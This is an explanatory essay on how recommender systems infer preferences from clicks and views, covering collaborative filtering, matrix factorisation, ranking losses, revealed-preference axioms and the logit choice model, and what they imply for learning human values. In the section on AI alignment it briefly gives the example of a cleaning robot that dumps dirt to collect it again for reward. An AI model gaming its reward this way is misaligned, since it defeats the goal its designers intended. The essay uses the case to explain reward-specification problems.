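# Inferring what people want from what they click and buy: collaborative filtering, revealed preference and the learning of human values

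## What could a click or a purchase tell us about a person?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person from a very large stock of videos, songs, news stories or products. Large recommender systems rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's response to an item from the recorded responses of many people to many items. Most of those responses are actions people took in passing, such as clicking, buying or watching to the end, and the companies that run these systems usually treat them as evidence of what people like. Economists have inferred preferences from purchases in a similar way since the 1930s. More recently, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, have hoped to learn human goals from behaviour in much the same way.

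Suppose a woman spends two hours one evening on a short-video app, which plays about 180 clips. About 130 show strangers quarrelling in public, and most of those play to the end. A dozen are woodworking lessons. She leaves nearly all of them partway through, but saves one for later. She swipes the rest away within seconds, and she doesn't rate any of the clips. She will probably open the app again tomorrow, and the recommender has to have something ready for her.

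*Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure on large platforms with three steps. A rule of thumb that needs little computing retrieves candidates, a more computationally intensive model scores them, and a last pass adjusts the order, for instance to keep similar clips apart. The score is usually a weighted sum of predicted engagement, signals of quality from surveys, and the output of classifiers that check content against the platform's policies. Engagement means recorded use, such as clicks, watch time or session length. According to teaching slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026), the system estimates how likely the user is to click, watch to the end, like, comment on or ignore each candidate. If engagement carries most of the weight, this woman's feed tomorrow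 will be mostly quarrels. Whether that is a good feed for her depends on what her log is evidence of.

### What the record might stand for

Nearly all the behaviour the app has stored is implicit feedback, which is recorded in passing, unlike explicit feedback such as ratings or answers, which a person gives on purpose. Schnabel and colleagues (2020) note that people give little explicit feedback because it takes effort. Implicit feedback takes no effort, but it leaves people little control over which of their actions will shape what they see next.

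Some of this behaviour may not involve a choice. The next clip starts by itself, and a few of the 130 quarrels may have played while she was out of the room making tea. The summer school's slides list a bare view as a possible sign of exposure only, meaning that the app put the item on her screen. When she did choose, she chose among the options she noticed, which at any moment were roughly to keep watching, to swipe, or to put the phone down. The app may also hold a forty-minute film about a boatbuilder that she would have loved, but if it never came up, her swipes are not evidence against it.

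Revealed preference is the preference that an observer attributes to a person because she chose one option when another was available. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, classify recommenders' use of past behaviour as a form of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks X above Y. A choice is an action that depends on what she believes as well as on how she ranks things, so an observer can attribute the wrong preference to her. Suppose she watched a clip for ninety seconds because its caption promised that a shouting man would turn out to be the shop's owner, and this never happened. She chose that clip over the next one because of a false belief, and she would now rank it near the bottom.

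One could ask her what she wants. Stated preference is what a person reports in a rating, a survey answer or a written instruction, and she might say that she wants more woodworking and fewer quarrels. There is a reasonable case for trusting her behaviour instead. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, describes people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger every time, or who want a town centre with independent bookshops but buy their books online. Stafford thinks it is partly right to trust the behaviour. Franklin and colleagues mention that people may not report honestly and that the phrasing of a question can influence the reply. They also say that recommender builders have largely moved away from ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it can't show that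 ratings were a worse guide to what people wanted, since the test already takes behaviour as the standard.

Perhaps she would choose differently under better conditions. A person's considered preferences are what she would choose with adequate information, time to reflect and self-control. Lazar and colleagues apply the idea to people who deplore angry content online and engage with it anyway. They suggest that in the moment these people may underestimate the cumulative harm, lack a decent alternative, or give in to an impulse. All of these could be true of the woman on the same evening. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances. Franklin and colleagues add that somebody has to pick the conditions, such as calm, full information and plenty of time, and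 that picking them already expresses a preference about which preferences should count. Some people feel that their true preferences show in the emotional parts of their lives. The woman might grant that she would choose woodworking on a quiet Sunday morning and still deny that this choice has more authority than the one she makes at nine o'clock on a weekday.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for her. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in material conditions, satisfied wishes, or mental states such as happiness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the wish-based view, welfare is close to considered preference, but the two still differ because people have preferences about much besides their own lives. If the clips in the example were footage from a war, she might decide after careful thought to keep watching because she believes she owes the people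 in them her attention, and then sleep badly for a month. She would have done what she chose on reflection, but on most views of welfare her life would have gone worse for it. The encyclopedia concludes from such cases that one cannot link preference strongly to both choice and welfare. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, argues that this problem arises because "preference" has two senses, each closely connected with only one of choice and welfare.

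The gap matters especially for collaborative filtering, because the method works by comparing people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a paper on systems that suggest places to visit, argues that two people who tend to go to the same places can differ a good deal in how they trade the cost of travel against enjoyment of the activity, so similar behaviour need not mean similar welfare. Likewise, a nurse who has just come off a run of night shifts might produce a log identical to the one from the evening of quarrels, but laugh a lot and lose nothing by sleeping until noon. A system that compares only their logs will treat the two people as near-perfect matches.

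Values are the standards by which a person judges options, including her own desires and choices. The woman may think it shabby to enjoy the humiliation of strangers, and she could think so even if the clips did her no harm. Ashton and Franklin (2022) classify such cases by whether a person likes or dislikes something and how she feels about liking or disliking it. Enjoying a film while wishing one didn't is a guilty pleasure. Disliking something while wishing one liked it is "guilty-hatred", which may be how she feels about the woodworking lessons she keeps abandoning. A guilty pleasure and a wholehearted one can look the same in the log. Other values may not appear in the log at all. Lazar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a public sphere that supports democratic deliberation, a value she can't show by clicking on any item a platform offers.

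### Two traditions

The phrase "collaborative filtering" comes from Tapestry, an experimental mail system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) used it to mean people helping one another filter documents by recording their reactions to what they read. The paper already discussed "implicit feedback", such as a reply to a message. A user who wanted the interesting messages from a busy technical newsgroup, but had no time to read it all, might know that Smith, Jones and O'Brien read everything and replied to the better messages. She could then write a filter for documents that any of the three had replied to. The user herself inferred that a message was interesting from Smith's reply, because she knew Smith's habits.

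GroupLens, a system for Usenet discussion groups, automated that step. Readers scored each article from 1 to 5. Servers correlated the scores to find readers with similar tastes, then used those readers' ratings to predict how much a given reader would like an article. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, based the predictions on the rule of thumb that "people who agreed in the past will probably agree again". A reader no longer had to know whose opinions she was relying on. The GroupLens software also timed how long people spent on each article, but its servers did not yet use those times in their predictions. Later methods, such as matrix factorisation, calculated predictions very differently, and watch time became a main input. 4TU.Ethics' *The Baptism of "Recommender Systems"* (2026) dates the name "recommender systems" to a 1997 article by Paul Resnick and Hal Varian,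 and argues that it made the technology sound like friendly advice and drew attention away from its influence on people.

The economists' tradition began as an attempt to say less about the mind. Nineteenth-century theories of demand explained purchases by the pleasure that goods gave, which nobody could measure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to free the theory of the consumer "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes) by starting from what people buy at given prices and incomes. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, describes the theory's core as a requirement that choices be consistent: someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not. Economists later refined this into a set of axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them did not follow Samuelson in trying to do without mental states,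 and today the approach is mainly used to derive a ranking from observed choices and to test whether choices are consistent enough to have one. In a 1937 paper on how people weigh the present against the future, Samuelson also disavowed any connection between the utility in his model and any concept of welfare.

### Why AI alignment took an interest

It is hard to write down what an AI system should aim at. A reward function is a numerical score for states and actions that represents what an agent is trying to achieve, and a hand-written one can reward the wrong behaviour. If a cleaning robot earns a point each time it picks up dirt, its best plan is to dump the dirt and pick it up again. People act on their goals all day, and databases record much of what they do, so one might try to infer their goals from those records instead. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell (1998)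 asked how to infer the reward function an agent pursues from the actions it takes, a problem that became known as inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it.

Inferring a person's reward function can be useful for more than imitation. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses the example of a self-driving car. The car could copy what human drivers do in each situation, or it could use their driving to estimate how much weight they give to the things that make driving good or bad, then work out its own behaviour from those weights. The weights describe the task more compactly, and they should still be useful on a road that no driver in the data had seen. Similarly, a correct reward function for the woman with the phone would help a bookshop or an assistant planning her weekend, whereas a rule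 such as "finishes quarrels, abandons lessons" would not. The function would have to account for the hour of sleep as well as the clips.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as finding a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". If her two hours were optimal, the reward function has to make two hours of mostly quarrels the best available way to get whatever she was pursuing. Later work allows for random mistakes, but this helps only somewhat. The mistakes people worry about here are not random, and it may be impossible to tell them apart from goals by observation alone.

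### Predicting a choice and knowing a want

Whether a model predicts what a person will do next is a separate question from whether it has found what she wants, but people often answer one and claim to have answered the other.

Engineers can check a model's predictions by hiding part of the log, having the model predict it, and counting the errors. They can't check a guess about what the woman wants this way, because the log doesn't record what she wants. Suppose one account is that she loves quarrels and finds woodworking dull, and another is that she would rather be learning to make a chair but finds quarrels hard to look away from when she is tired. If both accounts give a 90 per cent chance that she finishes watching the next quarrel, seeing her finish it doesn't change the odds between them. Seeing her finish a thousand more wouldn't either, as long as the two accounts give the same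 probability for each one.

A forecast of what she will watch is enough if engineers only need to decide which clips to load onto her phone in advance so that playback doesn't stutter. Anyone who chooses what to show her, and justifies the choice by saying that it gives her what she wants, needs more than a forecast. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, find this justification throughout research on recommenders, which describes systems as estimating users' preferences and using them to recommend items that are good for those users. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it instead alludes vaguely to economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since moved beyond. A company could consistently reply that it never promised anyone welfare and only wants people to come back, but it would then give up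 the claim to be serving users' preferences.

The log makes it quite unlikely that the woman is indifferent between the quarrels and the clips she swiped away in two seconds, and someone who has bought the same coffee every week for ten years most likely wants the coffee. Each conclusion depends on an assumption from outside the log, for instance that she was looking at the screen, or that ten years is long enough to notice a mistake. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, summarises an article by Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani. According to the summary, the article explains that watching someone's choices cannot tell us what she wants or what is best for her, which seems too strong if taken literally.

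On both accounts, the woman will watch quarrels if they appear, but the accounts have different implications for what the app should show her. If she loves quarrels, it is reasonable to show her more. If she is stuck on them, a better feed might lead with the lesson she saved, or stop at ten. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes that when a system can't distinguish between these kinds of people, it should either make no recommendation and let the user choose, or suggest something cautious that is less likely to leave the user worse off.

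## How does collaborative filtering turn behaviour into estimated preferences?

Collaborative filtering starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Suppose the table covers the woman with the phone and three other users of the app, Ben, Cara and Dan, and that a 1 means the person watched the clip to the end.

| | Shop quarrel | Bus quarrel | Joinery lesson | Boatbuilding film |
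|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 1 | | | |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | | |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Dan | | | 1 | 1 |

A real table has millions of rows and is almost entirely blank. The system has to fill each blank in her row with a number so that it can show her the clips with the highest numbers.

### Similar people and similar items

GroupLens looked for people whose ratings resembled hers, and the same idea works with completed clips. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a table of 1s and blanks, it is the number of clips two people both finished, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. She has finished one clip and Ben two, with one in common, so their similarity is 1/√(1 × 2), or 0.71. Her similarity to Cara is 1/√(1 × 3), or 0.58, and to Dan it is 0. A clip's score for her is the sum of her similarities to the people who finished it. The bus quarrel gets about 1.3,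 the joinery lesson about 0.6 and the boatbuilding film 0.

*BPR*, a paper on ranking by Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), describes how to compare columns instead. Three people finished the shop quarrel, two finished the bus quarrel, and two finished both, so the similarity of the two clips is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. A clip's score is the sum of its similarities to everything she has finished. She has finished only the shop quarrel, so the bus quarrel scores 0.82, the joinery lesson 0.41 and the film 0, the same order as before.

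Neither calculation uses anything about what the clips show. The boatbuilding film scores 0 only because its one viewer has nothing in common with her. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, count not needing information about content as a major attraction, because the method works in any domain and can pick up aspects of taste that are hard to describe. However, a new clip with no viewers can't get a useful score, which is called the "cold start" problem.

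### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation replaces these comparisons with a short list of numbers, or vector, for each person and each item. It predicts the preference of user $u$ for item $i$ by taking the inner product of their vectors, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

$$\hat{p}_{ui} = x_u^\top y_i$$

As Koren and colleagues explain it, each number in an item's vector measures how strongly the item has some feature, and the matching number in a person's vector measures her interest in that feature. Nobody chooses the features; an algorithm looks for the numbers that best reproduce the table.

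With two numbers per vector, and each blank counted as 0, the best least-squares fit to the small table gives the woman the vector (0.306, −0.242) and gives the clips these:

| Clip | Vector | Her predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Shop quarrel | (1.600, −0.511) | 0.61 |
| Bus quarrel | (1.293, −0.269) | 0.46 |
| Joinery lesson | (0.969, 0.992) | 0.06 |
| Boatbuilding film | (0.229, 0.892) | −0.15 |

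For the bus quarrel, the sum is 0.306 × 1.293 + (−0.242) × (−0.269) = 0.46. Vectors this short can't reproduce all sixteen cells, so even the shop quarrel, which she did finish, comes out at 0.61 instead of 1. This misfit is useful because a perfect fit would return 0 for every blank and so couldn't rank the clips she hasn't seen. With so few numbers, the model's description of her must partly fit Ben and Cara too, which raises her score for the bus quarrel.

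### Counting behaviour as confidence

With star ratings, engineers can fit the vectors to the ratings people gave and ignore the blanks, since some of those ratings are low. A log of completed clips holds only 1s, so a model fitted only to those 1s could predict 1 for every clip and make no errors. The model therefore has to be fitted to the blanks as well. Hu, Koren and Volinsky proposed a way to do this in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* in 2008, after building a recommender for a digital television service.

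Hu and colleagues began by warning that viewing records contain no negative feedback. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it, but she may also not have heard of it or have been out when it was on. The records are also noisy, since a purchase may be a gift or a disappointment, and the viewer in front of a television may be asleep. A higher number doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference, because a person may watch her favourite film once and a series she quite likes every week. But repeated viewing is less likely to be accidental, so they treated the numbers as a measure of confidence.

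Let $r_{ui}$ be the number of times user $u$ watched programme $i$, with 0.7 standing for 70 per cent of one showing. The model splits this into a preference and a confidence:

$$p_{ui} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{ui} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } r_{ui} = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha\, r_{ui}$$

They found that α = 40 worked well. Watching 70 per cent of a show then gives a preference of 1 with confidence 29, and watching it twice gives a preference of 1 with confidence 81. Never watching it gives a preference of 0 with confidence 1, so each blank is weak evidence against the show. The algorithm chooses the vectors that minimise

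$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\left(p_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \lVert x_u \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i \rVert^2\right)$$

The first sum runs over every pair of user and item, including the blanks. The second part penalises long vectors, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Engineers choose its weight, λ, by testing values on withheld records. The first sum can have billions of terms, but if the item vectors are held fixed, an exact formula gives the best user vectors, and vice versa. The algorithm therefore alternates between updating the two sets, typically for about ten rounds.

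In one such step on the small table, with the four clip vectors fixed and no penalty, the woman's one completed clip, the shop quarrel, gets a confidence of 41 and each of her blanks gets 1. Her vector moves to (0.492, −0.388). Her predicted value for the shop quarrel rises from 0.61 to 0.98, and the value for the bus quarrel, which she has never watched, rises from 0.46 to 0.74. So confidence and strength of preference aren't entirely separate. The 41 was meant to express how sure one can be that she likes the shop quarrel at all, but it also raises the scores of clips with nearby vectors, and the app sorts by score.

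Hu and colleagues tested the model on four weeks of records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes. Some recorders had taped the same programme for hours every day, producing counts in the hundreds, so for this test they used a logarithmic rule for confidence, $c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha \log(1 + r_{ui}/\epsilon)$ with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Under this rule, a programme that someone saw 1 per cent of gets about three-quarters of the confidence of one they watched to the end. The researchers also gave less weight to later programmes when a viewer stayed on the same channel. The third in a row counted half and the fifth almost nothing, because by then the viewer might have left the room or fallen asleep. The researchers had to supply this explanation themselves, since the boxes recorded only channels and times.

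The model then ranked all the programmes for each box, and the researchers checked where those watched the following week fell in the ranking. To make the test harder, they removed shows the household had already watched and ignored viewings of less than half a programme. With 200 numbers per vector, the average viewing fell 8.35 per cent of the way down the list. Random order would give 50 per cent, while ranking by popularity gave 16.46 and an item-based neighbourhood method gave 10.74. With 100 numbers per vector, the full model scored 8.56 per cent. Without the confidence weights it scored 10.49, and a model that fitted the raw counts as if they measured liking scored 13.40. These results support the warning about counts, at least for predicting viewing.

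Except for households with almost no viewing history, the model did no better for heavy viewers than for light ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that the heavy viewers were often several people sharing one television. If so, the model had estimated a single set of preferences for each shared television, which may not have matched those of anyone in the household.

### Ranking one item above another

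Rendle and colleagues point out that counting every blank as 0 trains the system to give the same score to all the clips she hasn't watched, even though those are the clips it will have to rank. Their alternative, Bayesian Personalised Ranking, makes the weaker assumption that a person prefers an item $i$ she consumed to an item $j$ she didn't. It makes no assumption about the order of two items she consumed, or of two she didn't.

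The method can use any model that gives each user and item a score $\hat{x}_{ui}$, including the inner product. It turns the gap between two scores into the probability that she prefers the first item, using the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which also appears in economists' logit choice model. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma\left(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}\right) + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2$$

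where the sum covers every case in which $u$ consumed $i$ but not $j$, and Θ stands for all the numbers in the model. Take the woman's scores from the first factorisation. The shop quarrel leads the bus quarrel by 0.15, so the model gives their assumed order a probability of 54 per cent, at a loss of 0.62. It leads the boatbuilding film by 0.76, which gives 68 per cent and a loss of 0.38. Each training step picks one such triple at random and adjusts the vectors to widen the gap, by more when the gap is small or the wrong way round.

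By this rule the woman prefers the shop quarrel to a film that the app never offered her. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the blanks include both items a person dislikes and items they haven't got to yet. They also assume that people act independently of one another, which fails when friends share clips with each other.

They tried the method on purchases from an online shop and on a sample of Netflix ratings. They hid one item per person and measured how often the model ranked it above items the person hadn't touched. On the Netflix data, vectors of 8 numbers did about as well with this loss as vectors of 128 numbers did with a weighted squared error like that of Hu and colleagues. But they had discarded the star values to turn the ratings into implicit feedback. The model therefore learned to predict which films a person would rate, and a film she had given one star counted as preferred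 to every film she hadn't rated.

### What other people's records add

The bus quarrel, the joinery lesson and the film are all blank in her row, so any information that distinguishes them comes from Ben, Cara and Dan. Pooling therefore lets a system guess about things a person has never encountered. It relies on the GroupLens rule of thumb about past agreement, and factorisation adds the assumption that a few dozen or a few hundred numbers can capture how people differ. Engineers can check this against later behaviour, and the television results suggest that it held fairly well.

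Pooling also assumes that an action means the same thing in every row, although the woman and the nurse could leave identical logs after very different evenings. In the television model, α is the same for everybody. If Ben finishes clips of quarrels because he enjoys them and Cara because she finds it hard to stop, the clips' vectors mix both motives, and this affects the woman's score.

With enough rows of data, random errors tend to cancel out, as when one person leaves the room while a quarrel is playing and another leaves during a joinery lesson. Errors that most people make in the same direction remain. If quarrels hold nearly everyone for longer than they would like, another million rows will make the estimate of their appeal more precise but no more accurate.

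### Why the vectors are not a portrait

In the small example, the second number in a clip's vector is positive for woodworking and negative for quarrels. One might conclude that the woman's −0.242 measures an aversion to crafts. But turn every vector through a quarter-circle, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. Her vector is now (0.242, 0.306) and the bus quarrel's is (0.269, 1.293), and their inner product is still 0.46. All the other predictions stay the same too. This works for any angle and any number of dimensions. If $R$ is a rotation, then

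$$(Rx_u)^\top (Ry_i) = x_u^\top R^\top R\, y_i = x_u^\top y_i$$

The vectors keep their lengths, so the penalty doesn't change either, and the fit gives no reason to choose one version over another.

A quantity is identified if ideal, unlimited data would leave only one value compatible with the assumptions. The separate numbers in a vector are not identified, however many people are in the table. When Koren and colleagues factorised the Netflix ratings, their first axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious films with strong female leads. The pattern was in the ratings, but rotated axes would have predicted every rating equally well, and people might have labelled them quite differently.

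Rotation doesn't change the angles between vectors, so engineers often use angles to judge which items are alike. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that this can fail too. One common penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices instead of to each separately. Stretching a coordinate in all the item vectors and shrinking it by the same factor in all the user vectors then changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. It does change the angles, and in an extreme case each item comes out similar only to itself. The penalty in the television model prevents this because it applies to each set of vectors separately. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that fixing the length of the vectors during training also removes the problem.

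This matters to anyone who hopes to learn what she cares about by inspecting the model, although it doesn't affect which clips the app shows.

### What a held-out test measures

Researchers compare recommenders mostly by held-out evaluation, which means hiding part of the log and having the model predict it. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, did this with a carefully tuned version of the 2008 television model. On one set of music-listening records, the model was given 80 per cent of each test listener's history and had to predict the rest. Its recall, roughly the share of hidden songs that appeared among its top 20 suggestions, was 0.309. Only one of the newer methods scored higher, yet earlier researchers had reported 0.211 for the same model. Small differences on these benchmarks may therefore reflect tuning more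 than method.

A model that scores much better than a popularity ranking must have found regularities that differ from person to person. But the hidden entries come from the same log as the visible ones. If a man falls asleep in front of the television every Friday, a model scores higher for predicting Friday's late programme. If the old recommender mostly showed the woman quarrels, the hidden part of her log is mostly quarrels too, and a model that ranks the boatbuilding film first scores lower, whatever she would have thought of the film. Researchers have ways to correct for exposure, but these rely on further assumptions.

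Hu and colleagues said much the same about their own test. They wrote that it measured how well a model predicts what users will do, whereas a recommender is supposed to lead people to things they might not have found otherwise. They doubted that anyone could evaluate this without in-depth user studies and surveys.

### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

The largest platforms have since changed much of this approach, and many now use sequence models, which take a person's recent actions in order and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, in which a model adapted from the company's Grok language model takes as input what a user has liked, replied to and shared. Each candidate post's score is the usual weighted sum, in this case of the predicted probabilities of fifteen actions. Blocking, muting and reporting carry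 negative weights, so this feed does use some negative feedback. X also still uses an inner product between a user vector and a post vector to find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Generative recommenders produce the identifier of the next item directly. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes one that YouTube uses to retrieve candidate videos. Each video gets a "semantic ID", a short series of codes computed from its content, so that similar videos share codes and a new video has an ID before anybody has watched it. This eases the cold-start problem. *Beyond Item IDs* (2026) reports that "satisfied views" of recently uploaded videos rose by 6.81 per cent when a major short-video platform switched its sequence model to such IDs.

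YouTube's model, a version of Google's Gemini, learns to generate the semantic ID of the video that a user actually clicked, and a hand-designed reward sets how much each click counts. The semantic IDs also depend partly on behaviour, because training makes the IDs of videos that people often watch together more similar. After seven days of logs, the model's top ten predictions included the next video on the eighth day 28 per cent of the time. For a version that started from random numbers instead of from Gemini, the figure was 27 per cent, once both had trained further on watch histories and video descriptions. Gemini's general knowledge therefore added little to this particular prediction. He and colleagues also report that, in live use, adding the model's suggestions raised click-through on short videos by 4.96 per cent. A measure of satisfaction, which YouTube evidently tracks as well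 as clicks, rose by 0.39 per cent, though the two scales aren't comparable.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative recommender for short videos run by the Chinese company Kuaishou. In the first stage of training, the model learns only from videos that the previous recommender had shown to people. To get beyond those videos, the engineers add reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes videos and a second network gives each one a "preference score". The second network has learned from clicks, views, long views, likes and similar records. The model is therefore trained towards predicted engagement, which the report calls aligning it with user preferences. The system raised time spent in Kuaishou's two apps by 0.54 and 1.24 per cent. The report also states that the field has no clear definition of which objectives correspond to a good recommendation.

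*Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that generates new videos to match a user's inferred interests and is trained partly on rewards from user feedback. Its developers have deployed it for advertising on a platform with more than 400 million daily users. An ordinary recommender can only reorder videos that people have uploaded, but if this system wrongly infers that someone wants to watch quarrels, it can generate more videos of them.

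## When does choosing one thing over another reveal a preference?

Bayesian Personalised Ranking assumes that a person prefers every item she consumed to every item she didn't. Economists also infer preferences from purchases, but only when the buyer could have afforded what she passed over. If she spends £5 on one basket of goods when another would have cost £4, she has turned the second one down. If the other would have cost £7, her purchase is no evidence of how she ranks the two. With this restriction, economists can state exactly which sets of purchases could have come from someone with fixed preferences.

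### Two days at a café

Let $p^t$ stand for the prices on day $t$ and $x^t$ for the bundle of goods she buys, so that $p^t \cdot x^t$ is what she spends. Her purchase directly reveals a preference for $x^t$ over another bundle $y$ if $y$ would have cost no more that day, in other words if $p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot y$. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that these preferences never run both ways. For any two different bundles,

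$$p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^s \cdot x^s < p^s \cdot x^t$$

If she could have afforded $x^s$ on the day she bought $x^t$, then on the day she bought $x^s$, $x^t$ must have cost more than she spent.

Suppose a café changes its prices overnight, and a customer spends £5 on each of two days.

| | Price of a coffee, a pastry | Coffees, pastries bought | Spent | Cost of the other day's bundle |
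|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1, £2 | 1, 2 | £5 | £4 |
| Tuesday | £2, £1 | 2, 1 | £5 | £4 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's bundle and another coffee for the same £5. If she always prefers more to less, she must rank Monday's bundle above Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's bundle and another pastry for £5, so she must also rank Tuesday's above Monday's. No single ranking fits both purchases. She bought more of whichever item was more expensive, perhaps because she takes a high price as a sign of quality, or because Monday's second pastry was for a colleague. The purchases alone don't show which explanation is right, or whether she made a mistake.

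Economists sometimes measure how serious a violation is by how much wasted spending they must allow for to make the choices consistent. Here, the contradiction disappears if an observer treats a bundle as rejected only when it cost less than 80 per cent of what she spent.

The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so it can miss a circle in which someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The generalised axiom also covers chains. If a chain of directly revealed preferences leads from $x^t$ to $x^s$, then $x^t$ must not have been strictly cheaper than $x^s$ on the day she bought $x^s$:

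$$x^t \text{ linked by a chain to } x^s \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^s \cdot x^s \le p^s \cdot x^t$$

The generalised axiom also allows for ties. A customer who spends the same amount on different bundles on two days with identical prices breaks the weak axiom but not the generalised one, since she may like the two bundles equally. The café customer breaks both axioms.

### What Afriat's theorem proves

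In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains it. A utility function assigns higher numbers to bundles the person prefers. "Well-behaved" means continuous, increasing (more is better) and concave (roughly, extra units add less and less). The function explains the purchases if each one has the highest utility of any bundle that the day's spending could buy. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, places the theorem at the end of a line of work that began with Samuelson. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker had shown that consistency conditions on choice had the same implications for demand as utility theory, and Afriat showed how to build the function from a finite set of data.

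The construction looks for a utility level $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each day such that, for every pair of days,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is what an extra pound would have been worth to her on day $t$. The inequality sets an upper limit on how good the other day's bundle can be, given what it would have cost. If such numbers exist, the lowest of these upper limits at each bundle is a utility function that explains the data.

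Take a second customer, who faces the same prices but buys three coffees and one pastry on Monday, then one coffee and three pastries on Tuesday. She spends £5 each time, and the other day's bundle would have cost £7. With $c$ coffees and $q$ pastries, her purchases fit the utility function

$$U(c,q) = \min(c + 2q,\; 2c + q)$$

The function $\min(c + 2q,\, 2c + q)$ explains both purchases. On Monday she can't spend more than £5, so $c + 2q$ can't exceed 5, and neither can the function. Her bundle has a value of 5, so she can't afford a better one. The same is true on Tuesday, when her budget limits $2c + q$ instead. This function ranks the two bundles equally. But $\min(c + 2q,\, 2c + q + 1)$ also explains both purchases, and it gives Tuesday's bundle 6 and Monday's 5. Adding the 1 to the first term instead reverses the order. Her purchases are consistent, but they don't show which of the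 two bundles she prefers.

The theorem therefore guarantees that a suitable ranking exists, but not that it is the only one or that she uses it to decide. Someone who picked bundles by rolling dice could also pass the test, especially if her budget varied so much that she couldn't afford the more expensive bundles on days when she had less to spend. Economists who estimate a utility function usually add assumptions about its form, then use it to predict choices from new sets of options. Checking those predictions tests the function further, much as recommenders are tested on held-out data.

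Clips on a short-video app have no individual prices, but the weak axiom also applies to choices from a menu. It rules out choosing A over B one time and B over A another. A feed hardly ever offers the same two clips together twice, so the woman's log would satisfy the axiom almost whatever she watched. If the observer groups clips into quarrels and lessons, she may violate it by finishing a quarrel at 9.02 and choosing a lesson over another quarrel at 9.05. It would be odd to conclude that she has no preference between the two kinds. Models for such data let choices vary and estimate how often she picks each.

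### Choice with noise

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a simple choice model in 1959. Each option $a$ has a positive weight $v(a)$, and the probability of choosing it from a set $S$ is its share of the total weight:

$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} v(b)}$$

If a quarrel has weight 4 and a lesson weight 1, she picks the quarrel 80 per cent of the time.

The logit model gets to the same rule from utilities. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, present it as a case of random utility, in which a person chooses the option with the highest value of $u(a) + \varepsilon(a)$. The first part is fixed and the second is noise, which may stand for passing moods or for things about the option that the observer can't see. If the noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer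 tail on the right, then Luce's weight is $v(a) = e^{u(a)}$. With two options, only the difference between the noise terms matters. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows the logistic curve, so

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}} = \sigma\big(u(a) - u(b)\big)$$

where σ is the same function as in Bayesian Personalised Ranking.

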